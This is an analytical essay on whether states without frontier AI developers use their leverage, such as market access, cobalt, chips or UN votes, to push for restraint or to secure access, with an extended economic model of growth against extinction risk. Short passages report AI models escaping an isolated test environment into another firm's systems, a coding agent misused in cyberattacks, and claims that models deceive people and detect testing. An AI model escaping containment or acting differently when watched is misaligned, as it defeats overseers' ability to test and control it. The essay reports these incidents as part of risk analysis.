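# Whether states without frontier AI use their leverage to reduce risk or to secure access

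## Which states are meant, what they can offer or withhold, and what they ask for

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program, reason about science and operate a computer. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. The other 190 or so states use what those companies sell or give away, and would share in any catastrophe the models caused. Some observers therefore expect these states to press the developers for caution, while others expect them to press for chips, models and money. Telling which is happening requires knowing what these states have to bargain with, what they ask for, and whether they ever use their leverage to get it.

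### Who builds the models and who bears the risk

A developer state is one whose companies build frontier AI, at present the United States and China. Any other state is a non-developer state, even if it trains smaller national models or hosts data centres. The boundary depends on how frontier AI is measured. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition in a Californian statute, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By outside estimates, no company in the twenty jurisdictions had passed that threshold as of 30 July 2026. Canada and France are borderline cases because Cohere and Mistral train and release general-purpose models, but with less computing. The amount of computing is only a proxy for capability, so a more efficient developer might catch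 up without passing the threshold.

Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, is also concentrated in the United States and China. It consists mostly of specialised chips in data centres. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the two countries hold 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and their companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives the split as roughly three-quarters for the United States and 15 percent for China. Both sources rely on data that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, so their figures amount to one estimate. The field is slightly wider below the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China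 with 30 and South Korea with 5.

Catastrophe risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Distance from the laboratories gives little protection against it. As Schwab and colleagues point out, a developer determines a model's abilities when training it, and every product later built on the model inherits them. They worry about abilities such as helping with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, breaking into computers, and resisting correction or shutdown. An engineered disease would not stay in the country whose company trained the model, and hacking already crosses borders. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, recount how a state-sponsored group used a coding agent from the American developer Anthropic against about thirty organisations in 2025. They also describe how, in July 2026, models from OpenAI got out of what the company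 believed was an isolated test environment and into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. These episodes fell far short of a catastrophe, but as in a catastrophe, the people affected had no part in building or testing the model.

Testing may also give less warning than hoped. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that frontier models can deceive people and can detect when they are being tested, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, an article from the UN information centre UNRIC. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the important dangers threaten all of humanity, whoever builds the systems. No such catastrophe has happened that could test this assumption, but it is hard to see why a country would be protected merely because it had built no frontier AI.

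Non-developer states can also lose access to the models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost them without warning. International users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July. The episode gives governments a reason to want more secure access to AI, regardless of how dangerous they think it is.

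### How unlike the non-developer states are

Norway is rich and has plenty of electricity. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will make frontier AI safety its main subject when it chairs the Nordic and Baltic countries' digital cooperation in 2027. Canada is also rich, but it has its own AI model company to look after.

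India has no frontier developer either, yet by mid-2026 it had eleven government-backed AI projects, more than any other country CNAS tracks. They include the projects behind the national models Sarvam and Param2. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that all the national models built from scratch for governments lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. The national models can still be good enough for a particular job, such as translating confidential documents for a Swiss canton.

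The United Arab Emirates has chosen to buy access to AI by funding data centres on its own soil. Together with Japan, it accounts for nearly two-thirds of the public money CNAS could find behind such national projects, although the totals mix announced plans with money already spent. One cloud system in Abu Dhabi has a budget of $3.54 billion. The University of Cape Town's shared computing centre for African researchers, one of the first projects of its kind in sub-Saharan Africa, has a grant of about $4.2 million, roughly 800 times less.

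In some states, electricity itself is scarce. The World Bank (2026) and its partner agencies count 655 million people without it, over 560 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030* attributes 80 percent of the gap to 22 countries. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the basic unit of frontier computing in 2026, needs 130 to 180 megawatts by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures. Low-income countries have 33.6 watts of renewable generating capacity per inhabitant, so one cluster would need the renewable capacity of about four to five million of their people. When a government in that position asks for "access to AI", it has to ask for power lines first, which Norway's government can take for granted.

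### What a state can offer or withhold

A state has leverage when it can offer or withhold something that a developer or a developer state wants. The most direct kind is access to its market. In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had made sexual images of women and children with it. Malaysia's regulator had asked for effective safeguards, but the company's answer relied on users to report abuses, and the regulator judged it insufficient (Berry 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February, after Musk's X Corp committed in writing to improve the service and prevent misuse.

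Not every state could have done this. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that a country that hosts none of the computing and makes up a small share of a provider's sales may have nobody to address its demands to, because each firm in the supply chain can truthfully say that the duty belongs to another. Few governments have written their market power into law. Among the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues examined, they found none outside the European Union that legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. A state's demands may also have no effect outside its own market. xAI told the Philippines, which had also blocked Grok, that it would modify the product for the local market. If a company can meet a demand with a local version, or with extra paperwork for one country, the model that everyone else uses does not change.

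Minerals are the leverage that African ministers mention most readily. The Democratic Republic of Congo, the largest producer of cobalt, has restricted exports of the metal since February 2025, first with a ban and from October with quotas. *Congo pivots westward under cover of cobalt controls* (Home, 2026) reports that China's imports of Congolese cobalt products fell from almost 200,000 tonnes in the first four months of 2025 to 5,000 in the same months of 2026, though problems with the new quota system also delayed shipments. Congo has also offered access to its cobalt, promising the United States priority in a December 2025 agreement (Diarra, 2026, *Congo Praises US Partnership as Critical Minerals Race Intensifies*).

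Further along the same supply chain, Taiwan makes advanced chips and South Korea makes memory, and a developer cannot quickly replace either. These two probably have the most leverage of any non-developer states, and very few others have comparable leverage. But their producers need imported machinery and materials, and Taiwan's foundries need their foreign customers, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes, so cutting off supply would hurt them too.

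Energy and sites matter because power and cooling equipment takes years to install and Americans are turning against data centres in their own neighbourhoods. A government with spare electricity and land can offer both, as Abu Dhabi does for the cloud system that the American company Oracle runs there on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The emirate also provides the project's $3.54 billion, but this is a weak example of capital as leverage, because the money goes towards cloud services and chips rather than a frontier developer, and whoever pays it comes to depend on American suppliers. States with these resources can also end up accepting conditions instead of setting them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Emirates as a state that accepted American terms in return for continued access.

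There is less evidence that states can use data and talent as leverage. India has AIKosha, a state platform for national datasets, which a developer might value if it wants its models to work well in Indian languages, but this is not an example of India bargaining over that data. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing Stanford, report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, but those people made their own choices. A government can try to make staying attractive, but it can hardly promise or withhold its engineers as it can cobalt.

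Even the poorest state has a vote and some say over whether international rules are seen as legitimate. Each member has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and common rules on AI would carry little authority if most members rejected them. The developers appear to want something like these rules. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, came to the Security Council in September 2026 to urge governments to cooperate, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). But a vote gives a state leverage only if someone wants it, and President Trump dismissed concern about AI risks as a "hoax", according to the same report.

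### What these states ask for

Their requests fall into four kinds. An access demand is a request for chips, computing power, models, finance, technology transfer or training. This includes most of what diplomats call capacity building, which means helping a state gain the skills, institutions and equipment to use and govern AI. An inclusion demand is a request to take part in making the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made one when she told the UN that every state should have the chance to shape the rules on a technology that will affect it. A protection demand is a request for safeguards against harm at home, such as liability or testing in local languages. Malaysia's demand over Grok was of this kind. A restraint demand is a request that developers limit what they build or how fast they build it, or that they build only under certain tests.

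Some statements are harder to classify than others. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, was clearly demanding access when he called for "technology transfer" in a speech at the UN in September 2026 (summarised in Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). In the same week, Congo's foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries cannot be "mere users" of technologies designed elsewhere. Taken alone, that could be a plea for a domestic industry, which is access, or for a say in the rules. The minister then objected to standards that developing countries had too little part in writing, so the statement counts as inclusion.

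"Mandatory pre-deployment testing" is harder to classify. The phrase comes from the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), whose signatories include Norway, Canada, Kenya and the Emirates. Such testing is protection if a national regulator checks whether a model gives safe medical advice in Swahili and keeps it off the Kenyan market if it does not, but restraint if a developer may not release a model anywhere until outside evaluators have found that it cannot help to make a weapon. The difference lies in what happens to a model that fails, which the Call does not specify. Because the Call addresses the companies that build frontier models and does not mention any one country's market, it is better read as asking for restraint, though of a weak sort.

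A speech can also contain two kinds of demand without linking them. Linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another, in this case access on restraint or restraint on access. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, came near it at the Security Council when he took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He expressed a worry but set no condition. South Africa's foreign minister similarly spoke of Africa's minerals and its stake in the rules in one address, but he did not link the two by saying what would happen to the minerals if Africa did not get that stake.

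### A test in three steps

We consider separately whether a state made a demand openly, whether it offered or withheld anything to get it met, and whether a developer changed course as a result.

A speech passes only the first step, because a company loses no customers, chips or electricity by ignoring it and gains nothing by complying. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the UN debate, counted 128 delegations that raised AI in 2026, up from five in 2022. The increase is good evidence of attention to AI, but not of bargaining. Speeches may well lead to later pressure, but the test would count that pressure at the second step. A serious weakness of the test is that it relies on the public record, so it will miss cases where governments bargain in private and a demand succeeds without anyone having stated it.

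Congo withheld cobalt and moved the world market. According to Home, the restrictions served to drain a surplus and raise prices, and Home mentions no demand about AI. Congolese ministers do raise cobalt when they speak about AI at the UN, but that does not make the quotas leverage over AI.

The Grok case passes all three steps, with some doubt about the last. Indonesia and Malaysia stated a demand, withheld their markets and obtained promises. But the European Union, Britain, India and France had also complained, and X had already limited image generation to paying users, so nobody can say how much of the change the two countries' blocks produced. Indonesia received only a written commitment, and its communications ministry restored access conditionally, under threat of another suspension, as Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026) reports. Both governments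 demanded protection, and neither asked xAI to build a less capable model or to build the next one more slowly.

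## The view that non-developer states will choose access over restraint

Indonesia and Malaysia gave up little when they blocked Grok, because their people could use other chatbots. A government that pressed for slower development of all frontier AI would risk more, and some people expect that hardly any will do it. They argue that growth is worth most to the poor, and that a state keeps the benefits of access for itself, while the benefits of restraint go to every country, including those that did nothing. A state that presses for limits may also lose chips and investment to a neighbour that does not.

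Nigeria came close to this position at the UN in September 2026. Delivering President Bola Tinubu's address, Vice President Kashim Shettima said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026) records that he compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. He then invited the world to work with Nigeria's young entrepreneurs and asked for cheaper finance for development in general. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further. Jahangir and Hendrix report that he promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively and offered companies limited liability and tax incentives. In the same week, however, Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI.

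Among analysts, Anton Leicht gives the fullest statement of this view. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he objects that campaigns for frontier regulation ask middle powers, states with some economic weight but no frontier developer, to spend scarce leverage over the United States on a benefit for the whole world. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two Carnegie Endowment colleagues advise some of these states to find a place in the AI supply chain that they can use to keep their access. Chatham House, the London think tank, recommends trading specialised national strengths for guaranteed long-term use of advanced models. All three advise governments but do not predict that governments will follow the advice. The economics of growth and risk gives a reason why they might.

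### What a year of AI progress is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises consumption per person at a rate g each year, and that each year of using it carries a probability d that everyone dies. After T years consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−dT). If u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consumption c, with death counted as zero, a planner chooses T to make e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) as large as possible. Another year of progress is worth having as long as

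g > d × v, where v = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Here u′(c) is the wellbeing that one more unit of consumption would add, so v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates v from the sums Americans pay or accept for small changes in their risk of death. These sums value the life of a forty-year-old with forty years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, which makes v about 6.

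Jones sets the growth rate, g, at 10 percent a year, far above the 2 percent that the United States has averaged for a century and a half. If the risk, d, is 1 percent, the 10 percent gain exceeds the expected loss of 6 percent, and progress should continue. If d is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent, and progress should stop immediately. Jones says the two risk figures are "completely made up", so they only illustrate how the rule works and should not be read as estimates of the danger.

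Jones makes only a qualitative point about poor countries, which is that their people would accept larger gambles because extra consumption benefits them more. The model treats the world as one economy, but we can extend it to a single country by adding a share, s, for how much of the growth reaches that country. The rule then becomes s × g > d × v. If AI adds 10 percent a year to consumption in the leading economy and 2 percent in Bangladesh, s is one-fifth.

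A poor country also has its own v. If utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, then v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of the country's consumption relative to the American level. At one-twentieth of that level, or $2,000 a year, the logarithm is about −3, so v is about 3. The following results use a g of 10 percent and a d of 1 percent.

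| Country | Share of growth (s) | Yearly gain (s × g) | Yearly loss (d × v) | Another year of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 100% | 10% | 6% | favoured |
| Rich | 60% | 6% | 6% | break-even |
| Poor | 100% | 10% | 3% | favoured |
| Poor | 30% | 3% | 3% | break-even |
| Poor | 20% | 2% | 3% | opposed |

With a full share of the growth, the poor country would tolerate an extinction risk of up to 3.3 percent a year, twice the rich country's limit, but with a one-fifth share it should want progress to stop. If its government obtains enough chips, models and training to raise the share to two-fifths, the gain rises to 4 percent while the loss stays at 3 percent. The country would then support progress even though it thinks the danger is as great as before. A developer state could therefore quiet calls for restraint by sharing the growth, without making the technology safer.

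Poor countries' share of the gains from AI is uncertain, but there are reasons to think it will be low. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, cites an IMF paper that used activity on Windows devices to show that language model use lags in poor countries. In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, the economist Daniel Björkegren points out that these countries have fewer knowledge workers for AI to assist, and asks whether advanced AI will let them leapfrog human knowledge work or leave them behind. Their share could even be negative. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) presents an IMF model from before the current boom in which investment flows out of a developing country towards richer ones that use more robots, so the developing country's output falls for a time. If robots replace only unskilled workers, the fall may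 be permanent. A country in that position would oppose further progress even if the extinction risk were zero.

The World Bank is more hopeful. People's Daily (2026), the Chinese state newspaper, reports that the Bank's World Development Report for 2026 presents AI as a new opportunity for development, and its headline describes AI as a possible "catch-up accelerator" for developing countries. None of these sources measures s, and a government that trusts the Bank's view will estimate s to be well above the break-even point.

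### How far the calculation can be trusted

With logarithmic utility, Jones's rule allows risks that few people would think sensible to take. Progress continues until v reaches g/d, which is 10 when the risk is 1 percent a year. The rich country gets there in 40 years, after running a one-in-three chance of extinction. The poor country with a full share starts from a v of 3 and takes 70 years, by which time its consumption has grown about 1,100-fold and the chance of extinction has reached one in two. Jones notes that much of the economic literature prefers utility functions in which extra consumption loses its value faster.

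Economists measure that loss of value with a number called relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, matching the American figure of 6 gives v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to the United States. For a country at one-twentieth of the American level, v is −0.65. In fact, v is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, about $5,700 a year, which implies, absurdly, that most people in poor countries would be better off dead. The curve fits Americans but bends too sharply to apply at $2,000 a year, so this version of the model cannot describe the poor country.

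One fix is to set a minimum value for v. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's argument that v should not fall below 1, because a person would surely give up a year's consumption to live through the year. With v at 1, the poor country breaks even at a share of only 10 percent, and the objector with a one-fifth share becomes a supporter. The broad claim that poorer people would accept more risk for the same growth holds under either assumption. But the 30 percent threshold depends on the value chosen for v, so it can't serve as an estimate for a real country.

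Health may give poor states a better reason to want AI than consumption does. A lower risk of ordinary death directly offsets a risk of extinction, because both are chances of dying, and this offset does not depend on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. In a fuller version of the model, Jones finds that with risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10 percent, society should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent. If AI also halved the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the limit would rise to 29 percent. A country where many people die of curable diseases might gain even more. But Björkegren describes health and farming services in poor countries that run on small models over mobile phones, and a pause at the frontier would not take those away, so a government could want today's AI in every clinic and still want the next generation of models delayed.

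The model includes future generations, but their number drops out of the simple rule because they would enjoy the extra growth as well as lose their lives in a catastrophe. The rule omits any loss from extinction beyond the sum of individual deaths. As Jones acknowledges, it treats a 10 percent chance that humanity ends like the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people think the end of humanity would be far worse. In the fuller version, placing more weight on the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero, unless AI also lengthens lives, when it can raise the acceptable risk instead. Faster growth without AI also lowers the acceptable risk, so a poor country that is already catching up has less reason to take the risk.

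The model also gives everyone the same d. Leicht's *The Delhi Gap*, written after the February 2026 AI summit in India, describes a trade fair where hundreds of thousands of people treated AI much like any other technology, and alongside it a small meeting of leaders who expected rapid progress towards advanced AI. A minister who puts the extinction risk at 0.1 percent a year will favour progress even with a one-fifth share, because the gain is 2 percent and the loss is 0.3 percent.

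Tinubu's address fits this explanation better than it fits Jones's. He called the fear paranoia and attributed much of it to distrust among people, rather than saying that growth was worth a risk to human survival. The anthropologist Payal Arora makes a related argument about the public. *The privilege of pessimism* (Arora, 2025) contrasts Western despair about digital technology with the hope of young people in the Global South, and calls pessimism a privilege. In an Ahram Online interview, *'Fear is a privilege'*, she added that people there still look at what they might gain. Looking at possible gains is different from weighing the risk of catastrophe and accepting it. The distinction matters for prediction because better evidence of danger could change the mind of someone who doubts the risk, but not of someone who has already accepted it for the sake of growth.

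Nor do governments decide like Jones's planner, who gives every citizen's wellbeing equal weight. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, an online commentary, calls it "a big if" to assume that society can decide collectively about AI. A president can open a data centre before the next election, but voters will never see a catastrophe that restraint averted. The officials who negotiate over AI also tend to be much richer than their fellow citizens. A minister with the average American's standard of living has a v of 6, and in the logarithmic version would want a 60 percent share of the growth before accepting the risk. Being richer might make ministers more cautious than voters, or more eager for a deal that benefits themselves.

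### Why a state would leave restraint to others

Unlike Jones's planner, Nigeria's government cannot stop AI progress. It can only decide whether to join an effort to make progress slower or safer, and joining has its own drawbacks. If the poor country with a v of 3 joined and annoyed a supplier enough to lose five percentage points of its share, while growth in the leading economy stayed the same, its consumption would grow by half a percentage point less each year. To make up for this, its campaign alone would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by 0.17 percentage points, a sixth of the total risk. Hardly any government could expect to achieve that by itself.

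A cut of 0.01 percentage points is easier to imagine, but it would be worth only 0.03 percent of consumption a year to the country that paid for it, far less than the 0.5 percent it gave up. If fifty such countries joined and each cut the risk by the same amount, each would gain 1.5 percent at a cost of 0.5 percent. Yet each would do better by staying out while the other forty-nine joined, since it would keep almost all of the gain and pay nothing. Economists call this free-riding, and it can defeat a worthwhile effort even when every government takes the risk seriously.

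Poverty strengthens the incentive to choose access over restraint. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that, at the value of life used in the United States, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. For the poor country, with a v of 3 and forty years of life remaining, the same method gives $2,400. People there value their lives no less but have far less money to spend, so one might expect rich states such as Norway to act first.

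A coalition could share the burden, but its members would be tempted to leave. Leicht discusses a plan from Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, under which middle powers would jointly threaten critical digital infrastructure to force the United States to accept limits. He praises its honesty about what success would require but dismisses it as unsellable because any member could gain a great deal by defecting. A scenario in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) shows the same incentive after countries have agreed to slow automation. Most comply, but one cheats and its factories capture the world market. The scenario illustrates the kind of cheating an agreement would have to prevent, but it is not evidence that states behave this way.

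*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers racing to deploy advanced AI. Because a catastrophe would hit all of them, its harm cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so in the model the prospect of even an enormous disaster does not slow the race. A non-developer state does not choose when to deploy, so if its pressure could lower the risk, the size of the disaster would still be a reason to apply that pressure. The result is relevant to such a state only if the state believes the race will continue whatever it does.

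States also have less reason to free-ride when one state can make a large difference. South Korea might change developers' plans by threatening to withhold its memory chips, while a speech from a small island state would not. Some safety work also benefits the country that funds it. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that investing in safety and security helps emerging economies to innovate and develop. If so, a government has a selfish reason to fund it. But tests that make a product more useful in one country are a form of protection, and a government could pay for them without asking a developer to build less.

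### Competition for chips and investment

The supposed penalty for pressing for restraint depends on whether suppliers would really turn elsewhere. Governments are competing for them. Milei's tax incentives were meant to attract investors, and the Gulf states have made chip agreements with Washington. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposed a stronger bid, in which a country would offer a developer a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, built within one to two years, in return for the same access as American users. At the power consumption of current chips, a gigawatt would run six or seven clusters of 100,000 chips. A country that was also campaigning for slower AI development would be an awkward place to build those clusters.

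Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes how Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, promoted American chips, cloud services and models at the Indian summit. In the same speech he said that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI. The accompanying export programme brought in the Export-Import Bank and other public lenders to help finance purchases. A government that wanted this financing could conclude that campaigning for binding limits would hurt its chances. That is an inference about motives, however, and the programme as Brookings describes it does not make a sale depend on the buyer's views about AI rules. Nor did the American licence order of June 2026 single out governments that campaigned for limits, since it applied to foreign users whether or not their governments had ever asked for restraint.

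The threat is weaker for two reasons. First, China also sells AI. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that African developers choose between models on practical grounds such as price and access, so a state that offended one supplier might still buy from the other. Second, the poorest states barely compete for data centres. *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026) argues that public debt leaves them little room for expensive industrial policy, and that they can still benefit by adopting existing AI. A government that cannot afford to bid for a giant data centre does not lose one by speaking up, though it may still fear losing aid or trade.

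Much then depends on what Winter-Levy and colleagues call the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If the gap is small, losing access to the best American models is only a nuisance, and a state can risk offending Washington. If it is large and progress is fast, they expect Washington to restrict the strongest models, and access becomes much more valuable. The danger of catastrophe may also be greatest when progress is fast, in which case governments would feel the most pressure to use their leverage to secure access just when restraint was most needed.

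Even proposals to pool leverage have tended to aim at access. After the June cut-off, Judith Dada sketched in the *Economist* a coalition that would combine Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment and Norwegian and Canadian energy. Its purpose, according to guywj's summary in *The Future's Not Set*, was to obtain American frontier AI on better terms. The same suppliers could in principle demand a slower race. Leicht thinks this would be economically suicidal, but allows that they might do it if AI damaged their economies badly enough, much as a negative share of growth would drive them to it in the model. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a plan that also begins with access, which it calls the biggest lever for keeping middle powers strong. The plan's second stage is to use that strength to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to help the United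 States or China disempower them. This would limit what developers may build, and a government could demand it out of pure self-interest.

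## The view that non-developer states will restrain developers

Self-interest is also the basis of the opposite prediction, that states without frontier AI will use their leverage to slow its development or limit what developers build. People who hold this view argue that such a state stands to lose if the race goes on. A catastrophe would kill its people along with everyone else, and if one country instead gets far enough ahead to dominate the world, the state will be among those dominated. eva b, a user of the online forum LessWrong who presented a draft agreement for middle powers there, calls the usual response a "Vassal's Wager": the state allies itself with a superpower and hopes that its sovereignty will survive the superpower's victory. But the state has little control over whether its ally builds AI safely, so a catastrophe may still kill its people even if its ally wins the race.

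Jones's rule can include this added risk. Suppose each year of racing carries a 1 percent risk of extinction and a 1 percent risk that a superpower gains lasting control over everyone else, which its subjects would count as half as bad as death. For them the effective risk is 1.5 percent. The rich country then needs 90 percent of the growth to break even instead of 60 percent, and the poor one 45 percent instead of 30. Citizens of a developer state face the added risk only if the other side wins. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a country that benefits from AI could still want the race to slow down.

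Non-developer states are the great majority, and their numbers help them set the agenda. In September 2026 France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). At that meeting Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States can veto any Council resolution, and General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding, so a majority that wanted to restrain developers would need leverage from chips, markets or energy as well as votes.

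### A coalition with penalties fixed in advance

Most detailed plans for stopping the AI race require the competing countries to agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies on the United States and China to lead. The two countries would cap the computing power used to train a model, track AI chips to check that nobody exceeds the cap, and prohibit research that moves AI closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Today's AI applications would remain available.

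The draft that eva b presented is meant for a world in which the superpowers refuse to accept a system of checks like MIRI's. Middle powers would form a coalition without them and press them to accept one. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the coalition, and imports of AI services from them. If a country went on to more dangerous research, the coalition would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence, because the drafters regard the most dangerous AI research as comparable to an imminent armed attack.

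To make the threat believable, the agreement would specify in advance the penalty for crossing each red line, and all members would impose it together. A developer state would know which penalty a given step would bring, and it would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition. The agreement would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. A government could therefore sign early without risking a superpower's retaliation alongside only two or three small countries. The drafters expect each new member to encourage others to join after that, because staying outside would become more harmful. Eventually one superpower could badly damage the other by joining, so each would have a reason to join first.

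The drafters cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for the trade restrictions. The chemical weapons treaty prohibits trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. But Washington and Moscow helped to write both treaties, and the superpowers have mostly used such restrictions against weaker states, so using them against the United States and China would be new.

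### Carney's technology stability board

In September 2026 Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, backed a much milder proposal, a worldwide body for "technology stability" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for dangers in the banking system and recommend common rules, and Carney chaired it for seven years. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the new board would evaluate AI models before their release. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) described it in *The Wall Street Journal* article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* as a body that would help set norms and constraints.

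Membership of the board is still open. Solomon discussed the board with his G7 counterparts and raised AI safety with other G20 countries. Carney took the wider subject to China in November, where he met President Xi Jinping. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that Canada's account of the meeting mentioned closer cooperation on governing AI but no coordinating body or timetable. The next day, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Carney suggested starting with ways to monitor AI and to share lessons from incidents. Both would be useful, but a developer could take part in them without delaying any model.

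The proposal, as Carney and Solomon have described it, includes no penalty for a company that ignores the board. The Financial Stability Board has no legal power over its members either. It relies on persuasion and peer review, which carry weight because its member governments, including the United States, regulate the world's largest banks. An AI board without the United States would have no member able to give orders to OpenAI or Anthropic at home, but a board that included it would need the consent of an administration that rejects global governance of AI. Members could still give the board real leverage by barring untested models from their own markets, but Carney has not proposed this.

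Carney also has more than one reason to be interested in the subject. After the American licence order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's two best models, he compared dependence on a few AI models to the links between large banks that spread the 2008 crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. A government worried about that danger wants several suppliers and secure contracts, and it might support a stability board that never asked anyone to build less. On 3 December Solomon was still telling reporters that something had to be set up very quickly, according to *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026).

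### Closing markets and holding data centres hostage

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wants countries to act without waiting for a coalition. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), called on every country to license AI developers, make their executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Countries would also bar from their markets any company that could not meet basic safety requirements.

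This threat is believable because a government can carry it out under its own law, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok. Its force depends on the size of the market, because a company has a commercial reason to accept any change that costs less than the sales it would otherwise lose. A country that provides 1 percent of a company's sales might get a better image filter, but if a year's delay would cost the company 10 percent of its sales, ten such countries would have to act together to make the delay worthwhile. Because recursive self-improvement happens inside the laboratory, a company could also stop selling to those countries and carry on with the research.

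Forethought, whose plan begins with securing access, is more concerned with how middle powers could hold the United States to a deal. One idea is to put American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space, so that breaking the deal would put the data centres at risk. Forethought also wants middle powers to build up factories, robots and semiconductor production, and wants those with nuclear weapons to keep enough to strike back after an attack. The plan would still allow a superintelligence to exist, so it might suit a government that fears American power more than it fears AI, but it would do little against a superintelligence that escaped everyone's control.

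### What has to go right

Pressure from non-developer states can work only if their governments recognize the risk, rank it above other aims and agree among themselves. They must also be able to withhold something a developer values and endure the retaliation.

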